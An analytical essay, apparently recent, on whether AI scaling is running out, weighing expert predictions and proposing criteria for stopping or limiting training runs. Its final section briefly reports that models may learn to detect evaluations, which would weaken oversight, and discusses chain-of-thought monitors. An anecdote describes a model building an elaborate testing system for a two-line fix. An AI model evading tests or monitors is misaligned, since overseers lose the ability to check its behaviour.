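Most of the apparent conflict between AI100 and the AI Index disappears because AI100 describes inputs and the AI Index describes results. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but a much higher capability score, so results can improve while one input barely changes. AI100 doesn't predict that progress will stop, and it ends by concluding that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

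"Constraints" can also mean that scaling continues, but more slowly. The AI Index estimates that the computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer whose largest training run kept the same share of the total would need a little under four years to make that run a hundred times larger.

The AI Index gives good evidence that capability had not levelled off. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that agents' success on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%. Agents solved 93% of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024. The evidence for acceleration is weaker, because a large gain in one year shows that progress was fast, but not that it was faster than the year before. The Index also cites AI use by organisations and students, which is weak evidence of capability, and a coding benchmark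 that OpenAI had already found to reject correct answers.

In the same report, the best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, and robots succeeded at 12% of household tasks. These failures are compatible with rapid overall progress, but they count against treating the headline as evidence of general intelligence.

The two reports would conflict if shortages of data and compute had already stopped base models from improving. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that this had not happened, at least at OpenAI. The company published those figures twelve days after AI100's report, so AI100's panel could not have considered them.

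The three expert projects also share people. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the AI100 panel, was also on AAAI's panel. Peter Norvig of Google contributed to AAAI's chapter on general intelligence and then joined the AI100 panel. Yolanda Gil co-chaired the AI Index and sat on AAAI's panel, while Toby Walsh was on both the AI100 panel and the AI Index steering committee. Agreement among the reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they came from three separate groups.

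### Who holds which view

In February 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI made one of the plainest claims for scaling by the head of a leading company. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which he listed as training compute, data and inference compute. His claim therefore covers much more than a base model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the long exponential trend continued, which he said was not certain. In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki tied his expectations more closely to pretraining.

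In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that developers must push scaling as far as possible, because it will be at least a key component of general intelligence and might be all of it. But he thought one or two further breakthroughs would probably be needed.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI and led much of its early work on scaling, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to an age of research with much bigger computers. He expected current methods to keep improving but to fall short of general intelligence. Yann LeCun went further, saying in March 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, repeated his long-standing version of that claim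 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

Nearly all of these people have money or reputation at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need investors or shareholders to accept enormous spending on data centres, which is easier if more compute reliably brings more intelligence. Pachocki's claims about loss also support his proposal for limits based partly on loss.

Several critics of scaling also have a commercial interest in the debate. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and investors valued it at $32 billion the following year, before it had a product. LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds world models. François Chollet co-founded Ndea to combine neural networks with automatic program writing, and Richard Sutton co-founded Oak Lab. Investors would have little reason to fund such start-ups if they thought larger language models would be enough. Marcus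 has founded two AI companies but is now better known as a critic of the industry, and a sudden end to progress would vindicate him.

University researchers have a subtler interest. AAAI notes that universities can't afford to develop the leading models, and asks whether scale might start to matter less. Researchers who can't run the largest experiments would benefit if it did. Because people on every side have interests, affiliation is a poor guide to who is right. It is more useful to ask whether a person would have said the same thing if the evidence had been different.

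### Predictions since 2022

The table lists prominent claims from both sides. Its entries on the November 2024 news reports are based partly on *The End of Scaling?*, an episode of the podcast muckrAIkers that collected those reports.

| Date | Claim | Could it be tested? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Marcus, in *Nautilus*: deep learning is hitting a wall, and scaling may be near diminishing returns | Partly; he gave no measure or deadline | GPT-4 came out a year later with lower loss and broader abilities, though models still make false statements, one of his main complaints |
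| May 2022 | Nando de Freitas of DeepMind: "the game is over" and what remains is about scale | Hardly; no deadline, and his list of remaining work included better memory and data | Scale kept helping, but reasoning training supplied much of the later progress |
| April 2023 | Altman: the era of ever larger models is ending, and OpenAI will improve them in other ways | Partly | Largely true of OpenAI's products until 2025, but it also built the larger GPT-4.5 |
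| October 2023 | Bill Gates: GPT technology has reached a plateau, though he might be wrong | Yes, once GPT-5 came out | Wrong about the product, which was far more capable than GPT-4; pretraining loss did change little for two years |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI: models could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Yes | Open; in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed about 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks alone |
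| November 2024 | The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters: gains from larger models are slowing | Partly | GPT-4.5's gain was modest, about what scaling laws predicted |
| December 2024 | Sutskever: pretraining as we know it will end, because data are not growing | Partly; no date, and "as we know it" is vague | Base models improved sharply in 2026; OpenAI has not said how far the method changed |
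| March 2025 | The computer scientist Stuart Russell: the benefits of conventional scaling have plateaued | Yes, given companies' records | OpenAI had barely tested greater scale by then, and its loss later fell |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: AI matching Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Mostly | Open until early 2027 |
| August 2025 | Marcus: GPT-5's weaknesses show that scaling will not produce AGI | Not with GPT-5, which probably used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 | Later base models were much better; the claim about AGI is open |
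| April 2026 | AI Index: capability is accelerating | Yes | METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace |
| November 2026 | AI100: scaling is meeting data and compute constraints | Partly | Too early to judge |
| November 2026 | Pachocki: new abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 | Yes, if OpenAI tests for them | Open |

AI100's previous edition, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), is an earlier example. It suggested that deep learning's dominance might be ending, but the 2026 edition has "The Scaling Era" in its title.

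The claims that fared worst came from people who mistook a change in how companies spent money for a limit on what models could do. Altman in 2023 and the reporters in 2024 described a real shift away from larger base models, but Gates and Russell went further and inferred a plateau.

Claims often become stronger when they are retold, so a check on whether a prediction failed should start with its original wording. The podcast muckrAIkers describes coverage by The Information and Bloomberg as reporting an "end of scaling", but the headlines it lists refer to slower improvement and companies "struggling". Constantin's headline for the AI100 report, that scaling is running out of road, also goes further than the report's own statement about constraints.

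LeCun made the most easily tested prediction of this period in January 2022. He said on a podcast that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. His wider argument about learning from the physical world may still be right, but this example was a poor one. The prediction was more informative than most of the tabulated claims because it was clear what would refute it.

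### How much weight to give the next claim

The number of failed predictions in the table does not show that optimists are usually right. The table contains famous claims, and people remember a confident prediction of a plateau when the next model proves it wrong. Also, a claim that models have stopped improving can fail within months, whereas a claim that scaling will eventually produce AGI cannot fail until a deadline passes, and many such claims have no deadline.

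The failures are also not independent, because the claims from late 2024 and early 2025 all responded to the same period of disappointing releases. Together they are closer to one mistake than to three. If progress does stop one day, the people who correctly say so will come after many others who were wrong. Earlier false alarms show that experts are poor at timing a plateau, but they don't rule one out.

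A critic's claim that scaling has plateaued is more informative the more that critic's claims depend on the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model family has reached a plateau. One critic would announce a plateau 90% of the time if it had and 60% of the time if it had not, so the announcement raises the probability to about 14%. A more selective critic would announce one 60% of the time if it had and 10% of the time if it had not, so the same announcement raises the probability to 40%.

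| Speaker and statement | Probability of a plateau beforehand | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent critic: "scaling has hit a wall" | 10% | 14% |
| Selective critic: "scaling has hit a wall" | 10% | 40% |
| Company head: "there is no wall" | 10% | 9% |

The last row assumes that the head of an AI company would deny a plateau 80% of the time if there were one and 95% of the time if there were not. Altman posted such a denial in November 2024. He turned out to be right, but he would probably have posted it even if there had been a plateau.

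These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured how selective Marcus or Altman is. Still, they suggest that a claim deserves the most attention when it goes against the speaker's usual position or financial interest. If Pachocki reported that a much larger base model had missed its predicted loss, that would be stronger evidence of a plateau than another essay by Marcus. Similarly, a concession from LeCun that a language model had learned to handle unfamiliar physical situations would be stronger evidence for scaling than another forecast from Altman.

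## Criteria for deciding when to stop scaling

A developer who waits for proof that scaling has stopped paying will probably train at least one very expensive model too many, but giving up after a single disappointing model may mean abandoning a method that still works. Choosing the measurements and thresholds before spending the money reduces both risks. Stopping here means not paying for the next, larger training run with the same method. The developer can continue research and resume scaling if costs fall or methods improve.

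| Measurement | Reason to stop or change course | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a large run, compared with a forecast from smaller runs | Loss is higher than every well-fitting curve predicts, by more than random variation | Developer, or a funder with access to the records |
| Distance to a fitted ceiling | The next affordable step would gain too little to matter, whichever well-fitting curve is right | Developer |
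| Cost of the next gain | It exceeds the expected return, or the money would earn more elsewhere | Developer and funder |
| Scores on tasks kept out of training | They stay flat over two or more large steps in compute while loss falls | Developer or an outside tester |
| A rival design's advantage in matched small runs | It grows with scale and should outweigh the cost of switching | Developer or university researchers |

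### Forecasting a large run from a ladder of small ones

A ladder is a series of training runs of increasing size that all use the same recipe. Suppose a developer is planning a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It trains five models at each of three smaller budgets (10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP), splitting the budget between model size and data differently for each model. All 15 runs together use less than 6% of the large run's compute. The developer then takes the lowest loss at each budget, fits curves to these losses and extends the curves to 10²⁵ FLOP.

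The tokenizer, data mixture and evaluation text have to stay the same throughout, but the learning rate and similar settings need tuning at each model size. Otherwise, poor settings for the small models can distort the slope of the fitted line, as happened to Kaplan's team. Choosing which small models to train also involves trade-offs. *ScAn-Bench* examines those between finding a good model immediately, exploring widely and fitting an accurate scaling law. A developer who trains only the most promising small models may learn little about the slope.

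The losses below are invented. Each curve has a different floor.

| | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | Forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 2.400 | 2.225 | 2.101 | – |
| Curve with a floor of 1.70 | 2.400 | 2.230 | 2.101 | 1.93 |
| Curve with a floor of 1.80 | 2.400 | 2.225 | 2.101 | 1.95 |
| Curve with a floor of 1.90 | 2.400 | 2.217 | 2.101 | 1.98 |

All three curves match the measurements to within 0.01, less than the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan's team estimated between runs with different random seeds. The curve with the highest floor predicts a loss slightly above 1.97 on the large run, though even 1.97 would look like a failure to someone who had fitted only the middle curve. The developer should add 0.02 to the highest prediction to allow for chance, and count the run as a miss only if its loss is above about 2.00.

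The developer should record this threshold before the large run starts, together with the recipe, the evaluation text and the list of runs used in the fit. Otherwise, people can choose the assumptions that suit them once they know the result. If the loss came out at 1.98, a supporter of the project could choose the floor of 1.90 and report that scaling had gone as predicted, while an opponent could choose 1.70 and report that the run had missed its forecast. Giving a copy of the forecast to a funder or an outside auditor makes it hard for the developer to revise it quietly.

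*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) argues that evidence could refute the claim that errors fall as a power law of compute, but not the claim that new abilities unexpectedly emerge as errors fall, because the second claim doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. A developer can make part of the second claim testable by naming the tasks and the expected scores before training.

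A successful forecast can also be misleading. If engineers improve the data halfway through the large run, the improvement may hide the fact that the scaling law is starting to fail.

### Telling a failed run from a failed approach

A missed forecast may result from an ordinary mistake. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, warns that getting better results from a bigger model is harder than people assume, and that much of the knowledge required is tacit. A developer can check when and where the loss went wrong before blaming the approach.

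| What the developer sees | Likely cause | Relatively cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss jumps suddenly and stays high | Hardware fault, software bug or bad batch of data | Restart from a copy saved before the jump and skip that data |
| Loss is too high from early in the run | Learning rate or other settings unsuited to the model's size | Make short runs at full size with other settings |
| Loss is too high on only one kind of text | Faulty or missing data | Inspect the data and train a small model on a corrected version |
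| Small models also miss their forecasts when trained with the large run's code and data | Something changed after the ladder | Undo the changes one at a time |
| Loss falls behind late in training, and by more in larger models | Repeated data, or a real bend in the scaling curve | Train a medium-sized model on fresh data |

The case against the approach becomes strong if the shortfall remains after these checks, appears again in a run of intermediate size, and grows with scale. If the scaling curve for a second recipe with different data bends at about the same compute, a bug is an unlikely explanation. Even then, the evidence shows only that one family of recipes has stopped improving as expected, not that every language model would.

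A funder can reduce the cost of a failure by paying in stages. Suppose the large run costs $1 billion, a run a tenth of its size costs $100 million, and there is a 30% chance that the training recipe will fail at full scale. If the smaller run would reveal 80% of such failures, doing it first saves $240 million on average, before subtracting its own cost. Leaving aside delays and false alarms, the smaller run pays for itself if the chance of failure is above 12.5%.

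### When the ceiling looks near

The ladder also gives a rough estimate of the gain from the next step. In the invented example, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would lower the loss by 0.056 if the floor is 1.70, but by only 0.030 if it is 1.90. A developer who needs a gain of at least 0.02 should continue in either case, and one who needs 0.07 should stop. If the requirement is 0.04, the decision depends on which floor is right, which the small runs can't determine, so the developer should do an intermediate run first.

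Pachocki expects small gains in loss near the floor to bring larger improvements in ability, so stopping when gains fall below a fixed minimum can be a mistake. For reinforcement learning, a reasonable threshold is a pass rate within 2 points of the estimated ceiling, since Khatri's team could estimate ceilings to within about 2 points. Reaching that threshold is a reason to stop running the current recipe, but not to give up on reinforcement learning.

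A developer can tell that a ceiling has moved by counting how many new models exceed it. Zhang and colleagues set their ceilings so that 2% of models at a given level of compute should exceed them. If 10% of the next generation did so, the old ceiling would be out of date, possibly because of a new architecture or training method. This check works only after someone has built the better models, so a developer cannot use it to predict that a ceiling is about to move.

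### When the next gain costs more than it returns

A training run is worth funding if its expected return exceeds its cost and no other use of the money would return more. Suppose a $1 billion run brings in an extra $10 billion, and each later run costs five times as much as the one before for the same extra return. The second run costs $5 billion and still makes a profit, but the third costs $25 billion and loses money, even if the model's loss is exactly what the scaling law predicts.

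Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares language models with airliners. Engineers in the 1960s expected ever faster airliners, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the extra cost and noise, and airliners today still resemble the Boeing 747. He suspects that for many uses, language models are close to the point where further improvement is not worth the added cost. In one example, a programmer asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a simple display bug. The model built its own system for running the program and taking screenshots, then made a two-line change. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better.

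His argument is persuasive for routine tasks, but it barely addresses the value of a model that can do work no existing model can do. Revenue from such a model could rise abruptly once the model is reliable enough to use without constant checking. A developer or funder who extended last year's revenue trend would miss this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls for more research on how revenue grows with investment in compute, and notes that the leaders' advantage in compute could shrink if that revenue has an upper limit.

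Competition can also reduce the return. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models the difference in loss between a developer whose compute budget grows exponentially and one who always spends $1,000 on training. The richer developer's lead grows at first, then shrinks as extra compute brings smaller gains. A funder who expects to profit from having the best model should therefore ask how long the lead will last. But a small lead in loss could be valuable if Pachocki is right about gains near the floor.

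### When loss improves but held-back tasks do not

For this test, the developer needs a private set of tasks that resemble the work it wants the model to do. It should give each model the same post-training, tools and inference compute. Post-training matters more for some tasks than for others. Zhang's team found that base models were already close to the best post-trained scores on a broad test of knowledge, but far below them on mathematics and following instructions. A developer who tested only base models could wrongly conclude that scale had done nothing for mathematics.

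The number of tasks determines how small a gain can be distinguished from no gain. If two models each succeed about half the time on separate samples of 1,000 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a true gain of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. With 4,000 tasks per model, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces it further.

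If scores stay flat through two successive increases in compute, the developer has good reason to delay a third, provided the scores are well above chance and well below the maximum. If the scores are near chance, the developer should first check for progress that the main score doesn't measure, such as gains from fine-tuning. If there is none, the money may be better spent on post-training or on data that exercise the missing skill.

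### When a rival design gains with scale

A developer can train its current design and a rival design at several compute budgets, using the same data and compute for both. At each budget, it measures how many times more compute the current design would need to match the rival's loss. Suppose the results are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. If the trend continues, the rival's advantage at 10²⁵ FLOP will be about 1.5. A different rival with a constant advantage of 1.3 would look equally good at 10²³ FLOP but would save less compute at 10²⁵ FLOP.

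The developer should switch if the low end of the forecast still outweighs the work of rewriting software and retuning settings and the delay to the next model. In this example it might not, because errors of less than 10% in each measurement could make a constant advantage of 1.2 look like growth from 1.1 to 1.3. Adding a rung to both ladders would be better than switching immediately.

Unequal tuning can also bias the comparison. Engineers who have spent years on the current design know which settings suit it, and may try only a few for the rival. Enthusiasts for the rival may instead tune the current design too little. Both designs need the same tuning budget and testing on tasks as well as loss.

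### How much compute to spend on searching

A developer can start looking for a better method before scaling fails. Suppose it diverts 10% of its compute to the search. The main run keeps 90%, which reduces its compute by about 0.046 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 0.9 ≈ −0.046). If success would multiply effective compute by ten, it would add one order of magnitude. With a probability of success p, the expected change is p − 0.046 orders of magnitude, so the search is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds about 4.6%.

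More generally, if the developer diverts a fraction f and success multiplies effective compute by g, the search pays when

p > −log₁₀(1 − f) / log₁₀ g

| Share of compute diverted | Success multiplies compute by 1.8 | By 3 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 17.9% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 38.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| 50% | Never pays | 63.1% | 30.1% |

Chen's team measured the 1.8 advantage in its largest direct comparison. An improvement of that size justifies a 10% search only if the chance of finding it is at least about one in six.

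The calculation assumes that value rises with the logarithm of compute. If value rose in proportion to compute, spending 10% of the budget to search for a tenfold gain would be worthwhile with only a 1.2% chance of success. But if a developer needed the full budget to reach a certain level of ability, and anything less were worthless, the search would have to be more likely to succeed than the full run.

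The test also assumes that a discovery comes in time for the main run and works at full scale. If the search has a 10% chance of finding something that looks good in small models, and half of such discoveries fail in large ones, the chance of a discovery that works at full scale is 5%, which barely passes the test. A discovery that comes too late can still improve later models, which makes the search more worthwhile unless competitors would soon have published the same idea. Researchers' time also counts against the search, but a failed search may still be useful if it rules out a bad idea.

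The case for diverting a modest share of compute to searching is strong under most of these assumptions, because the main run loses so little. If reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.15, a run with 10% less compute has about 1.6% more reducible loss. If the reducible loss is 0.25, that is an increase of 0.004, well within the variation from random seeds. The case for diverting half the compute is much weaker.

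Scaling and the search for better methods also help each other. A better method makes later compute more valuable, and a larger computer lets researchers test more ideas at scales large enough to be informative. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever told Patel that today's models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and he describes his start-up as "squarely an age of research company". A start-up that expects a very large gain from a better method can reasonably devote most of its compute to finding one, while a company with a successful product and a scaling law that still holds has less reason to do so.

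### Sara Hooker's case against size

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led research at Cohere, argues more generally against relying on scale. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she examined rules that apply to models above a set amount of compute and asked whether bigger is always better. In her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones.

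*The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* describes some of Hooker's evidence. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also found a systematic trend in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models.

These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor measure of a model's quality, but they are weaker evidence against compute as a measure. Llama-3 8B's training used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's used about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon had more than 22 times the parameters but only about five times the training compute. The smaller model in each pair was also newer. Its success shows that methods and data improved, but a larger model trained with the new methods might still have been better.

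In February 2026, Zhang's team revisited Hooker's argument using a later version of the leaderboard and found that the results depend on the task. Many large models scored lower in difficult mathematics than the best small model available at the time, but large models kept a clear advantage on a broad test of knowledge.

Even the mathematics result doesn't show that size has stopped mattering, because Zhang's team estimated that larger models still had higher limits on both tests. If the logarithms in the team's formula are natural, doubling a 13-billion-parameter model would raise the limit from 52% to about 60% on the knowledge test and from 94% to about 96% in mathematics. The mathematics gain looks small mainly because the limit is already close to 100%. Among models released after the leaderboard closed, the limit in mathematics also rose mostly at the high-compute end.

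Hooker's argument therefore supports trying a better small model before training a larger one, especially for mathematics. But it gives little reason to stop scaling when the goal is broad knowledge or when nobody has tested a large model with the latest methods.

### Limits from data, power and cost

A developer may have to stop scaling for lack of resources even if larger models would still be better. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human-written text could supply about 300 trillion training tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would support a training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. The interval corresponds to runs from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Developers who train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to use, would run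 out of text sooner. Synthetic data and private data could postpone the limit.

The power a training run needs depends on how many chips it uses. Transformer reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data, and that a run a hundred times larger would need about 800,000 of the newer H100 chips for months. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the larger run would need about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. More efficient chips or a longer run would reduce this, and splitting the run across several sites would reduce the power needed at each.

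Cost could become the limit sooner. Raffel cites Epoch's estimate that the cost of training a model grows about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. If those costs grew fivefold a year, they would reach $250 billion after two years and $1.25 trillion after three. Spending will almost certainly have to grow more slowly than that unless revenue rises extremely fast. Progress need not slow as much, because Epoch also estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

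An outside forecaster can track spending more easily than loss. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written before OpenAI released o3 to the public, recommends watching whether investment in data centres keeps growing geometrically. It also recommends watching for a model, preferably by the end of 2025, that is larger than its contemporaries and improves in many areas at once. OpenAI's largest fall in pretraining loss came after that date, so a forecaster who applied the deadline strictly to OpenAI would have mistaken a pause for a limit. Spending is also ambiguous, because companies build data centres to serve customers as well as to train models, and they may be wrong about the returns.

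### Stopping because the gains are dangerous

Under all the rules so far, a developer stops when scaling brings too little improvement, but OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would limit scaling for safety. Jakub Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The agreement would set a first limit, state what developers must achieve before passing it, and eventually add further limits.

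Pachocki fears that AI will speed up its own development before monitoring can keep pace. According to Free Press Journal, he thinks AI systems could find simple ideas that researchers have overlooked and produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. He also expects current evaluations to become less reliable as models get better at detecting tests. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

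A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute because perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining methods. If those improvements let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, a fixed compute limit allows increasingly capable models. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a much better basis than compute alone for this reason, though he is unsure it is exactly the right measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR also welcomes it as a natural measure for setting limits.

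But a developer could stop pretraining at the agreed loss and then make the model much more capable with reinforcement learning, which a limit on perplexity alone would miss. The developer could also manipulate the perplexity figure, as Kaplan has warned. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to address both problems, but he hasn't specified them.

Pachocki has not proposed a value for the first limit or a date for it to take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't settle how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it. Sam Altman supports the idea, but a shared limit would also require agreement from rivals such as Google, Anthropic and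 Meta. Hindustan Times questions whether developers of downloadable models would accept one.

A ladder of small runs could help developers stay within a safety limit, but they would have to act on weaker evidence than when judging whether scaling has failed. A developer should conclude that scaling has failed only if the result is worse than every well-fitting curve predicts, but it should act to avoid crossing a safety limit if even one of those curves predicts a crossing. Suppose the limit in the invented example is a loss of 1.96, which two of the three curves predict the planned run will cross. The developer should then either plan a smaller run or measure loss throughout training and stop before it reaches 1.96.
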